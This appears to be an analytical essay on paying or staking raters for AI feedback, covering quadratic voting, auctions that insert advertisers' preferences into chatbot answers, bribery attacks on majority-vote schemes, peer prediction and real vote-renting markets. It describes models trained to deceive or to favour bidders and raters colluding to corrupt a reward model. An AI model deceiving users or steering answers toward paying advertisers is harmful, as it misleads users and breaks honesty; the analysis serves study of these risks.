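One vote per person has a weakness, since a faint preference counts as much as a strong one. Suppose 60 people slightly like decorative symbols in a chatbot's answers, while 40 people dislike them because their screen readers read every symbol aloud. The 60 would win the vote. But if each of them would pay a cent to get their way, and each of the 40 would pay a dollar, weighting the ratings by payment would reverse the result, with 40 dollars against 60 cents. Willingness to pay, the most that somebody would give up for an outcome, is also harder to fake than a claim to care a lot.

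Stakes provide less of this information because raters can reuse the same tokens on every question. A limit on voting power, like Steemit's, gives raters some reason to save their votes for what matters to them.

The main objection to payment is that a dollar means less to the rich. Roughly,

willingness to pay = benefit from the outcome / value of an extra dollar to that person.

If an extra dollar matters a tenth as much to a richer rater as to a poorer one, the richer rater will pay ten times as much for the same benefit. The payment reflects both strength of preference and wealth, and the trainer can't separate the two without knowing each rater's finances.

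Quadratic voting is partly a reply to this objection. Voters buy votes, and n votes cost n² dollars, so one vote costs 1 dollar and ten votes cost 100. Suppose each extra vote raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. Someone who would gain 200 dollars from winning values an extra vote at 2 dollars. They buy one vote, because a second would cost another 3 dollars. Someone who would gain 2,000 dollars values an extra vote at 20 dollars. They buy ten, because the tenth costs 19 dollars and the eleventh would cost 21. The second person has ten times as much to gain and buys ten times as many votes. At a flat price per vote, that person might keep buying until they outvoted everyone else.

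Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, note that only a quadratic price makes the number of votes people buy proportional to how much they value the result. The argument assumes that every voter has the same chance of changing the result with an extra vote. They show that this assumption fails when voters respond to one another strategically, but prove that the system still approaches the efficient outcome as the number of voters grows.

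That outcome is efficient as measured in dollars, however. Under quadratic pricing, a hundred times the money buys only ten times the votes. But a voter whose wealth makes them willing to pay ten times as much for the same benefit still buys ten times as many votes, just like a voter who cares ten times as much.

Giving every rater the same number of voting credits removes the influence of wealth, as *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) explains. A rater with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one comparison or one vote on each of 100 comparisons. How raters spend their credits shows which comparisons matter most to each of them, but not whether one rater cares more than another about everything. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) lists other ways to distribute credits, including selling them or allocating them in proportion to the stock people hold,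 and these two methods bring back the influence of wealth. Quadratic rules also reward people who split their money among several accounts.

Even if a trainer could measure willingness to pay perfectly, they would mainly learn who expects to gain from changing the model. One rating among hundreds of thousands barely affects a reward model, so an ordinary user has almost no reason to pay for it. A company that profits each time the AI recommends its product has much more reason to pay.

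### Auctions for what an AI writes

Economists and computer scientists have designed auctions for that kind of customer. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, let each advertiser submit a language model that writes the text it would like, together with a bid. A language model writes by giving probabilities to the possible next words and picking one at random. The auction averages the advertisers' probabilities, weighted by their bids:

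combined probability = Σ bid(i) · probability(i) / Σ bid(i).

Dütting and colleagues give an example with an invented resort and airline, both in Hawaii. Suppose the resort bids 3 and the airline bids 1. If the resort's model gives the word "stay" a probability of 0.6 and the airline's model gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.475. When the bids are similar, the result can be a joint advertisement for flying to Hawaii and staying at the resort. The paper contrasts this method with mechanisms that don't use money, which give every participant equal weight.

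To set the price, the auctioneer keeps the random draw fixed and works out which word lower bids would have produced. An advertiser whose bid didn't change the word pays nothing. Otherwise, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same word. The auction is for space a website has set aside for advertising, so there is no need to balance the advertisers' wishes against a user's need for a good answer.

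Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, take the idea into the answers themselves. Their auction aims to maximize

average total reward to advertisers − τ × KL(new model, original model).

This is the usual RLHF objective with the advertisers' rewards in place of the score learned from human raters. The platform generates perhaps 20 candidate replies, collects each advertiser's valuation of every reply, and picks one at random with odds that favor high valuations. In one example, a user asks for effective ways to learn an instrument online, and the reply recommends an online music school and an instrument shop, both advertisers. When the auction chooses among replies generated without information about the advertisers, the reply advises the user to practice regularly and find a good teacher.

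The payments make honesty each advertiser's best strategy, whatever the others do, so the auction can accurately measure what advertisers want. Soumalias and colleagues acknowledge that this generally conflicts with what users want. The objective includes the user's interest only as closeness to the original model, and the platform sets how much that closeness counts by choosing τ. The experiments covered 50 invented questions and measured usefulness to the user by the same closeness.

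That auction leaves the model's parameters alone. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, put bids into training, which makes their method the closest of these to payment-weighted feedback. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, calculate the reward for a reply as

reward = Σ bid(i) · predicted click rate(i) + a penalty term for badly inserted ads.

Zhao and colleagues sample several replies and train the model to prefer the one with the highest reward to those with clearly lower rewards. Suppose one reply promotes a company that bids 2 dollars and has a predicted click rate of 5 percent, while another promotes a company that bids 50 cents and has a rate of 12 percent. Multiplying bid by click rate gives rewards of 0.10 and 0.06, so the model learns to prefer the first reply, although users would click on the second more than twice as often. The model sees the current bids whenever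 it answers, so it learns to favor whichever company brings in more money at the time, rather than one company permanently. They tested the system with simulated users.

Other designs vary in how much they consider users. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) defines social welfare as the benefit to advertisers plus the benefit to the platform, so it leaves out the benefit to users. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) takes into account that ads can make answers worse and excludes any ad worth less than a minimum, which is higher for less relevant ads. But under its formula, an ad half as relevant still qualifies if the advertiser values the placement twice as much.

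Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured part of the conflict in *LLMAdBench*. They inserted the same ad at four places in the same answer, did this for 258 chatbot conversations, and collected 18,576 human judgments. More noticeable placements tended to be less popular overall. When the ad was labeled "sponsored", people's preference shifted toward putting it at the end. The study varied only the position and labeling of ads, so it can't show how much worse an answer becomes when a bidder changes the advice itself.

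Search companies have faced a similar choice. According to *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025), most popular search engines have policies against using advertisers' bids or ad revenue to decide which searches to suggest to users. Google makes an exception for one product, which lets publishers consider revenue when choosing the suggestions on their own pages.

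## Paying raters for agreement

Slashing is supposed to make raters careful, but without an answer key it penalizes disagreement with the majority instead of bad judgment. Many schemes also reward voters who side with the majority. Bittensor's Yuma Consensus partly does this, as does UMA, whose token holders vote on disputed facts. Such payments encourage careful judgment only if judging carefully is the best way to predict how others will vote.

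### Why voters might settle on the truth

The economist Thomas Schelling asked where and when people would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal (Lesaege, George and Ast, *Kleros*, 2021). Other places would work just as well, but each person thinks of this one and expects the other to think of it too. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point, or Schelling point.

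*SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) proposed using focal points to supply blockchains with facts about the outside world. In the version that Lesaege and colleagues describe, the system asks every token holder to vote in secret on whether it rained in Paris that morning. Voters in the majority gain 10 percent more coins, and those in the minority lose 10 percent of theirs. A liar gains only if most other voters tell the same lie, whereas anyone who saw the weather in Paris knows the true answer.

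AI ratings are a harder case. Checking a long piece of code may take an hour, and two raters who check it may still disagree. A standard comparison also has only two options, so raters have only one wrong answer to coordinate on. The rule "choose the longer answer" would work as a focal point, and raters could follow it without reading either answer.

*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) models jurors who care only about their pay. Each juror decides how much effort to spend on a yes-or-no case, then whether to vote for or against their own conclusion. Their pay depends on how many others vote the same way. If nobody makes an effort, the votes are coin flips, and a juror who studied the case couldn't predict them any better. Making no effort is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. Every equilibrium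 in which the jury is probably right also has a counterpart in which each juror votes the opposite way and the jury is probably wrong. The jurors agree just as often in both, so they earn the same.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated 100 jurors who began by making some effort and voting honestly, then adjusted to the results over 50 rounds. When the reward for joining the majority was less than about 2.5 times the cost of that initial effort, verdicts were mostly random. Above that level, the jury was reliably right if enough jurors were well informed, meaning that effort brought them closer to the truth, and reliably wrong if most were misinformed, meaning that effort led them further from it. Slashing could therefore make knowledgeable raters more careful, but it could also make raters who share a misconception more consistent in their mistakes.

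### Voting for what others will say

Even when most raters are honest, a rater who notices something unusual has a reason not to report it. Suppose raters check a chatbot's medical answers and call 75 percent of them accurate. When one rater finds an answer accurate, a second rater agrees 80 percent of the time. Errors are easy to miss, so when one rater finds an error, the second also reports one only 40 percent of the time.

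Suppose a rater, Lena, finds an error in an AI's answer. If she earns a dollar for matching another rater, she can expect 40 cents for reporting the error and 60 cents for calling the answer accurate. If she chooses the higher expected payment, the trainer would lose the rating it most needed.

Kleros, a service that settles online disputes, has studied such behavior among real voters. It draws jurors at random, and a person's chance of selection is proportional to how much of its token, PNK, they stake. Jurors who vote against the final ruling lose part of their stake to those who voted for it. A University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog post describes this as giving jurors an incentive to think about the other jurors.

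In July 2018 Kleros launched a test in which jurors decided whether disputed images showed a "Doge", the Shiba Inu from an internet meme. According to Kleros' *Doges on Trial*, 49 addresses had staked tokens by late October and jurors had cast 905 votes. They were unanimous in 155 of 189 voting sessions.

Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* points out that "Doge" was also the title of Venice's chief magistrate. A juror who knew this might honestly think a portrait of a Venetian Doge belonged on the list, but vote against it because other jurors might not know. Submitters could add an explanation to the image, and Kleros found that this seemed to help. A trainer could likewise let raters attach evidence, so Lena could point to the error instead of hoping others would spot it.

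The jurors' treatment of images showing both a Shiba Inu and a cat is more troubling. Under the rules, an image only had to contain a Doge, so these images should have qualified. Two of the 11 got onto the list in early August, but jurors rejected the other nine, and most of the later votes were unanimous. Kleros describes this as a sort of precedent. The jurors agreed more as they departed from the rules, and a trainer who saw only the growing agreement might mistake it for better quality.

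The same test offers some evidence that jurors would not have profited from giving the same answer every time without looking. About 70 percent of all votes were "not Doge", but Kleros calculates that a juror who always voted that way would have lost 48.9 more deposits than they won. Unanimous votes left no losing deposits to share, and mistakes in divided votes were costly. The calculation leaves out the fee jurors earned per vote, which was about 0.01 ETH, then worth roughly $2.50.

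Kleros also checked for copying, since jurors could see earlier votes on the blockchain. In the divided votes it examined, 11 of the 35 losing votes came after the round's result was settled. Random timing would have produced about 13, so there was no clear sign that late voters were following the majority. But these jurors were recognizing dogs, which takes a second, and copying would save much more work for someone judging a long technical answer.

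### The P + epsilon bribe

Paying for agreement also allows a bribe that costs the briber nothing if it succeeds. Andrew Miller devised the attack, and Buterin (2015) published it in *The P + epsilon Attack*. In the title, P is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose 101 people vote on whether answer A or answer B is better, and everyone in the majority earns $10. A is better, but a briber wants B to win. The briber promises $11 to everyone who votes for B, payable only if B loses.

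| A voter's choice | Payment if A wins | Payment if B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for A | $10 | $0 |
| Vote for B, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote for B, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, a voter who expects A to win earns $11 by choosing B and $10 by choosing A. A voter who expects B to win earns $10 by choosing B and nothing by choosing A. Everyone therefore votes for B, and B wins. The briber owes nothing, and the scheme itself pays the voters for the wrong answer. Voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the briber bears the risk of failure.

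The voters have to believe that the briber would pay. Buterin suggests that the briber could lock the money in a smart contract (a blockchain program that pays out automatically) or use a trusted escrow service. At most 50 people can vote for B while B loses, so the briber needs to set aside $550 and gets it all back after winning. The argument also assumes that most voters care more about the payment than about answering honestly.

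A commenter on DanielVarga's *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015) questioned whether B is the dominant choice, since the game seems to have more than one equilibrium. It does have another, in which 51 people vote for A and 50 for B, so A wins and the briber owes $550. A B voter who switched would earn $10 instead of $11, and an A voter who switched would make B win and still earn $10, so nobody gains by switching alone. But every A voter would rather be one of the 50, and if just one of them switches, B wins and the briber pays nothing. Buterin considered having voters aim for a near-even split and concluded that, for this reason, the split would not last.

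Slashing, which takes a deposit from voters in the minority, makes the attack harder to finance. If the deposit is $100, the briber has to promise more than $110, because someone who votes for B when A wins loses both the deposit and the $10 reward. At $111 per voter, the briber needs $5,550 instead of $550, though a successful attack still costs nothing. Larger deposits therefore keep out people who can't raise the money, but not a company that can. Buterin's *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) likewise describes the danger as an attacker willing to commit a large enough bribe.

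Another reply is to let the next round of voting decide who deserved a reward in this one, so that an attacker would seem to need control of every future round. But Buterin notes that if the attacker actually paid for one corrupt future round, voters who expected it would have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in every round before it.

Someone who wants A to win could make a counter-offer. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that the resulting bidding war may give even a basic scheme some protection. If a defender promises $11 to everyone who votes for A and loses, each voter would prefer to be on the losing side, and the briber whose side loses may have to pay up to 50 people, which makes an attack risky. But this protection requires a defender who knows about the bribe and cares enough about the result to put up money, and few people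 would do that for one comparison among thousands.

Buterin observes that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic that attackers can't be sure of winning. Schemes that pay for agreement might survive for the same reason.

### What happened when Kleros tested the bribe

In Kleros, jurors' pay depends on the final ruling, not on the majority in their own round. Each case starts with a small panel, and an appeal sends it to a larger one. Suppose seven jurors each risk 100 tokens, six of them accept a bribe, and a later panel reverses their decision. The one honest juror, whom Kleros calls the "lone voice of reason", collects all 600 tokens the others lose.

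To make accepting the bribe safe for all seven jurors, the briber would have to promise each of them a little over 700 tokens, enough to cover the lost deposit and the forgone 600, or about 4,900 in total. The total rises with the square of the number of jurors, so a panel of 70 would require 490,000. The briber can avoid this by promising to pay only the jurors in whichever round is the last, but then accepting is safe only for jurors who know that nobody can appeal again.

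Kleros' Doge test included both kinds of offer. Kleros' *Dispute Revolution* reports that people first wrote ordinary bribe offers on their images and won few votes with them. Smart contracts then guaranteed P + epsilon bribes to jurors in the first two rounds of six disputes. In one, the bribed side won both rounds. A community member appealed, and a third panel, which was offered no bribe, reversed the result by 14 votes to 0.

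A seventh case, Dispute 94, went through all five possible appeals. The bribe applied only to the last round, which the jurors knew was final. They were in the position Buterin describes, yet only 24 of 122 votes went to the briber's side. Across all the guaranteed bribes, the briber's side got 33 of 163 votes, or about 20 percent.

Kleros calculates that such a low figure would have been very unlikely if holders of half the stake had been willing to accept a bribe. But the calculation treats every vote as independent, and many votes came from the same people. Of the ten jurors who voted at least twice on bribed cases, eight always voted the same way. Kleros acknowledges that the result may be closer to a census of its few dozen jurors than to a sample of a large population.

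Those jurors were also unusual. Kleros suggests that many wanted the project to succeed, found the offer too complicated, or feared a hidden flaw in the contract. Several said the bribe was too small. The test shows that people don't automatically take a bribe because it's the best move in game theory, but it doesn't show how strangers would respond to a larger, simpler offer, especially after seeing earlier bribers pay.

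Appeals are also expensive. In Dispute 94, jurors cast 230 votes to decide whether a single image showed a Doge. At 0.01 ETH per vote, that cost roughly $550. No trainer could afford that for each of several hundred thousand comparisons. A trainer could send only a small random sample to larger panels, but then most corrupted ratings would go unreviewed.

### Paying for information instead of agreement

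Peer prediction is meant to remove Lena's reason to hide the error. It pays raters for how much their reports help predict other raters' reports, rather than simply for matching them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

In their design, the platform turns Lena's report into a forecast of what another rater will say. If she reports "accurate", it gives an 80 percent chance that the other rater will also say "accurate". If she reports "error", it lowers the chance of "accurate" to 60 percent. It then pays her according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the other rater's actual report. Since Lena found an error, the other rater will say "accurate" 60 percent of the time.

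| Lena's report | Score if the other says "accurate" | Score if the other says "error" | Her average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" | log 0.8 = −0.22 | log 0.2 = −1.61 | −0.78 |
| "Error" | log 0.6 = −0.51 | log 0.4 = −0.92 | −0.67 |

Rating honestly now pays Lena more, even though she expects the other rater to disagree with her. The platform can add a fixed amount to make every payment positive. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proved that honesty is each rater's best response when the others are honest, provided the platform knows the underlying probabilities.

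The proof doesn't cover raters who plan together. If everyone agrees to say "accurate" every time, each rater always scores −0.22. Honest raters average −0.54, so the group earns more by not reading the answers.

Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes the need for the platform to know the probabilities. Raters give their own answer and also predict how common each answer will be. An answer earns

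log(actual share of raters who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Raters earn a separate score for accurate predictions. Suppose 35 of 100 raters report an error. Those 35 predict that 40 percent of raters will do so, while the other 65 predict 20 percent. The average prediction is about 25 percent, so "error" is more common than people expected and earns log(0.35/0.25), or about 0.32. "Accurate" is less common than expected and earns −0.11. Lena can therefore do well with a minority opinion.

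Prelec proved that in a large pool whose members share the same background assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium scores higher on the answers. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that they will, the score is the logarithm of 1, which is 0. But a group that colludes secretly can profit. Suppose 30 of the 65 raters who found the answer accurate agree to report an error instead. The share reporting an error rises to 65 percent, which nobody outside the group expected, and the score for "error" rises to 0.58. The colluders earn that instead of −0.11, and they can also predict the final shares perfectly.

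*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a payment rule that uses ratings of many items and requires no predictions. The rule pays two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts the rate at which they would agree by chance, estimated from their reports on different items. In Lena's pool, two honest raters agree on the same item 70 percent of the time. Since each says "accurate" 75 percent of the time, they would agree by chance 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, of the time. Honest raters therefore earn 0.075 on average. Raters who always say "accurate" agree 100 percent of the time on both the same item and different items, so they earn nothing.

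For yes-or-no questions on which raters do better than chance, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that effort and honesty form an equilibrium with the highest possible pay. The proof assumes that each rater's reports depend on their own assessment of the item. Raters can violate this assumption by agreeing to base their reports on another visible feature. Suppose they say "accurate" whenever an answer is longer than 200 words, and half the answers are. They then always agree on the same item but agree only half the time on different ones, so each earns 0.5, more than six times the honest rate. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn to favor long answers.

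Stake weighting doesn't prevent this kind of coordination. If one person runs several accounts and the platform compares those accounts' ratings with each other, that person can earn money for agreeing with themselves.

### Training language models by peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models instead of human raters. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer with and without seeing another's. The score for the answer that the expert sees is

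log P(other answer, given this one) − log P(other answer).

If seeing the first answer raises the expert's estimate for the second from 0.2 to 0.4, the first answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. Qiu and colleagues then trained a model to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest-scoring ones.

They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they used 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. Three honest copies of the model and one instructed to deceive supplied the answers, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored them. This restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers as a guide, and worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly.

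The method was much less dependable outside science. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between models' average scores and their actual accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The questions all had known answers, so the results don't show that the method would work for matters of taste, such as the two goldfish poems.

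Qiu and colleagues often got better results from small experts than from large ones, and they recommend choosing an expert by testing the candidates on questions with known answers. A trainer who wants to avoid using an answer key would therefore still need a small one to set up the system.

Their theorems cover a single participant who deceives while the others stay honest, and they call collusion a challenging problem that needs further research. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. The deceptive models were only following the same instruction, whereas paid raters could choose their answers to raise one another's scores.

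## Markets for votes: Steemit, Curve and Arbitrum

Payment rules for raters only affect people who cast their own votes. Many token holders would rather rent out their votes, and several platforms have had markets for this for years. The fee is often a tiny fraction of the tokens' price, so an attacker can control a large stake while risking very little money.

### What a rented vote costs

The rental price of a vote is what a buyer pays to use one token's voting weight, for a single question or for a set period. To compare platforms, it helps to express it as a share of the token's market price:

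rental price = fee / (number of tokens × price per token).

A buyer who pays $1,000 for one use of a million tokens worth 50 cents each pays a rental price of 0.2 percent.

The price is low partly because holders who never vote give up almost nothing by delegating. They keep their tokens, can usually withdraw the delegation at any time, and are paid for voting power they weren't using. As with bribes, each holder bears only a small part of any harm the buyer does, so even a small fee can be worth accepting.

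Borrowing also limits what sellers can charge. At 5 percent annual interest, borrowing a token for a week costs about 0.1 percent of its price. A buyer with enough collateral for a loan won't pay much more than that to rent. The rental price rises when several buyers compete for the same votes, or when the vote controls something whose value everyone can calculate.

### Steemit's vote sellers

Steemit, the social media site that weights votes by users' holdings, also pays people for posting and voting. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) works out the payment rules from Steemit's source code, then examines 539 million operations by 1.12 million users from March 2016 to August 2018.

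To give their votes weight, users lock up Steemit's token, STEEM, which they can withdraw in 13 weekly installments. In August 2018 Steemit distributed about 53,800 new STEEM a day to posts, worth roughly $135,000 at the exchange rate Li and Palanisamy used. Each post's share depended on the total weight of the votes it received in its first seven days. The author got at least 75 percent of the reward, and the voters shared the rest. Users could also lend each other voting weight, so someone with 100 tokens who lent out 50 and borrowed 30 voted with a weight of 80.

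Voters earned more by voting early. Leaving aside a penalty for very early votes, each voter's share of the voters' reward was

(√(weight before the vote + voter's weight) − √(weight before the vote)) / √(final weight).

If a post ends with a total voting weight of 100, a voter with a weight of 4 gets 20 percent of the voters' reward for voting first, but only 2 percent for voting last. Steemit reduced the reward for votes in the first 30 minutes, with the largest reduction for the earliest. Even so, Li and Palanisamy found a peak in voting weight six seconds after publication, too soon for anyone to have read the post, and another just after the 30 minutes ended. Users with larger holdings contributed more to both peaks than those with the smallest, so having more at stake seems to have made people more careful about timing, which does not help produce careful judgments.

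These rules made it profitable to buy votes, whatever the quality of the post. If a vote moves $20 of the daily rewards to a post, the author receives $15. An author who pays $12 for the vote makes $3, and the seller keeps the $12 plus some of the voters' $5. The money comes from other authors, whose share of the rewards shrinks.

To find such deals, Li and Palanisamy looked for payments whose attached message contained only a link to a recent post by the payer. They counted a payment as a suspected purchase if the recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication. Of 18,172,530 transfers, 5,031,737 carried only a link, and a matching vote followed 2,939,051 of those, or 16.17 percent of all transfers. The busiest seller made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million, or a little under $9 per trade.

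The 16 percent is a share of payments, not votes. Users cast more than 21 million votes on posts in August 2018 alone, so the suspected purchases were a small fraction of votes by number. But sellers tended to vote with large stakes, and Li and Palanisamy don't report the sellers' share of total voting weight.

The method misses buyers who paid in another currency, wrote something else in the message, or paid one account and received votes from another. Li and Palanisamy expected sellers to switch to Bitcoin or more private currencies if anyone used the method against them. The method could also mistake an innocent gift for a purchase if the recipient would have voted for the post anyway. Such gifts probably explain few of the cases, since many suspected sellers had account names containing words such as "boost", "promote" or "upvote".

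Many sellers voted with other people's stake. Li and Palanisamy traced the delegations to the 30 highest-earning suspected sellers and found that large holders were renting them voting weight for regular payments. The largest lender had earned more than $1.5 million and also had major influence in the elections for the operators of Steemit's blockchain. Stake weighting relies on the person with money at risk to do the judging, but these holders lent their stake to sellers, who cast the votes for posts whose authors had bought them.

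In August 2019, Steem, the blockchain behind Steemit, raised the voters' share of rewards to half and gave users a separate allowance for downvotes. In the example above, a voter who collected the whole voters' share would now earn $10 instead of $5 without selling their vote. But a seller could still charge the author up to $10 on top, so selling remained more profitable than voting honestly. The downvote allowance made buying votes riskier because other holders could cancel bought votes without using up their ordinary votes. It is unclear how much vote selling continued on Steem, or on Hive, the offshoot that many of its users moved to in 2020.

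### Curve, where buying votes is normal

Curve is a cryptocurrency exchange where paying for votes is open and routine. People deposit tokens in Curve's trading pools, and Curve rewards them partly with new CRV, its own token. CRV holders vote on how much of the new CRV goes to each pool. To vote, they lock their tokens for up to four years and receive vote-escrowed CRV, or veCRV, which they can't sell. Locking 1,000 CRV for four years gives 1,000 veCRV, and locking it for one year gives 250. Reppo's veREPPO uses a similar lock.

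Such locks are meant to favor people committed to a project's future, but holders can still sell their votes while their tokens are locked. Convex, a service built on Curve, collects CRV from holders and locks it permanently. People who lock Convex's own token, CVX, for about four months decide how Convex votes. On another service, Votium, projects offer to pay CVX holders who vote for a particular pool. A project can therefore buy votes backed by permanently locked CRV without locking any tokens itself.

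*An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, by Colebrander and Nave, describes a similar market, Hidden Hand, which had handled more than $35 million in payments for votes. Holders can let Hidden Hand cast their votes wherever they earn the most, in return for 4 percent of the proceeds.

Votes of this kind can be fairly expensive, because buyers know what each vote is worth. If a million votes direct $100,000 of new tokens, each vote directs 10 cents' worth. A project can pay up to 10 cents per vote without spending more than it would by rewarding its depositors directly. Competition between projects pushes the price toward that limit.

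This trade has a reasonable defense. In *DAO Discussion*, a 2025 thread on the forum of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, one participant argued that people will always rent out tokens that carry any kind of power, and that fighting this means fighting the nature of such tokens. On Curve, the votes divide up a subsidy that CRV holders fund, because new tokens dilute their holdings. A project that bids more presumably expects to gain more from the subsidy, and the votes don't need to be sincere opinions about which pool is best. Colebrander and Nave note that even there, the market favors projects with more money.

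A quality rating has to be a sincere opinion because the trainer uses it to judge the answer. If somebody pays raters to choose a particular answer, their ratings reflect the buyer's preference rather than the answer's quality. Vote buying also harms different people in the two systems. CRV holders can see where the new tokens go and collect payments for their votes, while users of an AI model receive none of the money and cannot know that anyone paid.

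Colebrander and Nave suggest that vote buying can sometimes lead to better decisions. Their main example is Tribe DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which is a group whose token holders vote on its spending and rules. In April 2022 an attacker took $80 million from lending pools connected to Tribe DAO. Its token holders voted to compensate the victims, then narrowly reversed the decision. Two victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had together lost about $21 million. They publicly offered holders about 10 cents per token, more than $9 million in total, to support repayment, and in September the holders approved repayment.

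The result may well have been fair, but the buyers stood to recover more than twice what they offered. The size of their offer reflected how much they had to gain, and someone with a weaker case and more money could have offered more.

The other example is a hypothetical purchase of votes. In June 2023 the lending service Aave rejected a proposal from its risk adviser, Gauntlet, to stop users from borrowing more against CRV. Aave accepted the advice in August, after a sharp fall in CRV's price in late July nearly caused large losses. Colebrander and Nave suggest that a third party could have bought enough votes to pass the proposal in June. But Curve's founder was borrowing against more than 288 million CRV on Aave and would have had an obvious reason to bid for votes against it.

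### Renting 19 million votes on Arbitrum

Holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, vote on the network's spending and rules through Arbitrum DAO. ARB gives its holders no share of revenue, so many have little use for it between votes. LobbyFi, a vote market, offers a small income to holders who delegate their votes to it. It sells the use of the whole pool of votes for one proposal at a time. A buyer can pay a fixed price, or the two sides can bid against each other in an auction. If the bids don't reach a minimum, LobbyFi abstains.

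In early 2025 one holder delegated about 18 million ARB to LobbyFi, which raised LobbyFi's share of Arbitrum's votes from about 1 percent to 10 percent. Colebrander and Nave collected LobbyFi's fixed asking prices, including these from March 27, 2025.

| Proposal | Price for the whole pool | Price per 1,000 votes | Rental price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMC's preferred allocation | 0.66 ETH | $0.07 | 0.018% |
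| Arbitrum Onboarding V2 | 1 ETH | $0.10 | 0.026% |
| Sky gateway contracts | 10 ETH | $1.04 | 0.273% |
| Timeboost and Nova fee swap | 18.85 ETH | $1.88 | 0.494% |

LobbyFi sets these prices itself. When a proposal has a clear beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charges about 1 percent of what it expects the beneficiary to gain. The price therefore depends on what the vote is worth to the buyer and has little to do with the value of the tokens behind it.

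The people supplying the votes earned very little. Colebrander and Nave found that LobbyFi's fixed-price sales came to 5.2 ETH in the first quarter of 2025, or about 0.2 percent of the tokens' value. At that rate, a holder with $10,000 of ARB would have made about $20 in three months. More than 92 percent of the tokens came from a single wallet, so the low return shows how cheaply one large holder was willing to sell. Other holders might have wanted more, but a buyer may need only one large holder willing to sell that cheaply.

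The best-known sale involved an election for three seats on a committee that oversees OpCo, a company that carries out work for Arbitrum DAO. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ETH, or about $10,000, for the use of 19.3 million votes and cast them for Joseph Schiarizzi. The tokens behind them were worth about $6.5 million, so the fee was about 0.15 percent of their value. The article uses a lower exchange rate elsewhere, which would make the fee about $7,400, or 0.11 percent.

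CryptoSlate also points out that the seat would pay nearly $100,000 over a year, about ten times the fee. The buyer would benefit from that pay only by sharing in it, and Schiarizzi denied asking for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky." But according to *Oversight and Transparency Committee (OAT)* (2026), the committee also approves OpCo's budgets and salaries and reviews its deals with outside companies. Somebody hoping for a contract could gain far more from a friendly member than the member earns.

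### The official result

Schiarizzi didn't win. Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* (2025) gives the final count, and these were the top six of the 12 candidates.

| Candidate | Votes (millions) |
|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.59 |
| A.J. Warner | 50.21 |
| Frisson | 40.74 |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.31 |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.30 |
| Marc Zeller | 7.41 |

Some news reports got this wrong. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) said the purchase had helped Schiarizzi secure a seat, and dated the purchase to April 6, three days after voting closed. The three winners later appointed Breuer, who had finished fifth, and the investor Gavin Wang as additional members, according to a June update from OpCo (2025).

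Without the 19.3 million rented votes, Schiarizzi would have had about 7 million and finished sixth. In an election for five seats, the rented votes would have put Schiarizzi on the committee in place of Zeller.

With three seats available, Schiarizzi fell 14.4 million votes short. At LobbyFi's price those votes would have cost less than 4 ETH, but LobbyFi had already sold its entire pool. Borrowing the same number of tokens for a week at 5 percent a year would have cost under $5,000 in interest, but the buyer would have needed several million dollars in collateral and enough time to arrange the loan. The buyer probably failed because too few votes were for sale, not because of their price.

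One participant in *DAO Discussion* believed that delegates (people who vote with tokens that others have assigned to them) could respond only because LobbyFi made the purchase public. The participant also noted that many had said they were voting strategically for other candidates. Frisson's total may therefore include votes meant to keep Schiarizzi out, so the count can't show how close a secret purchase would have come to winning.

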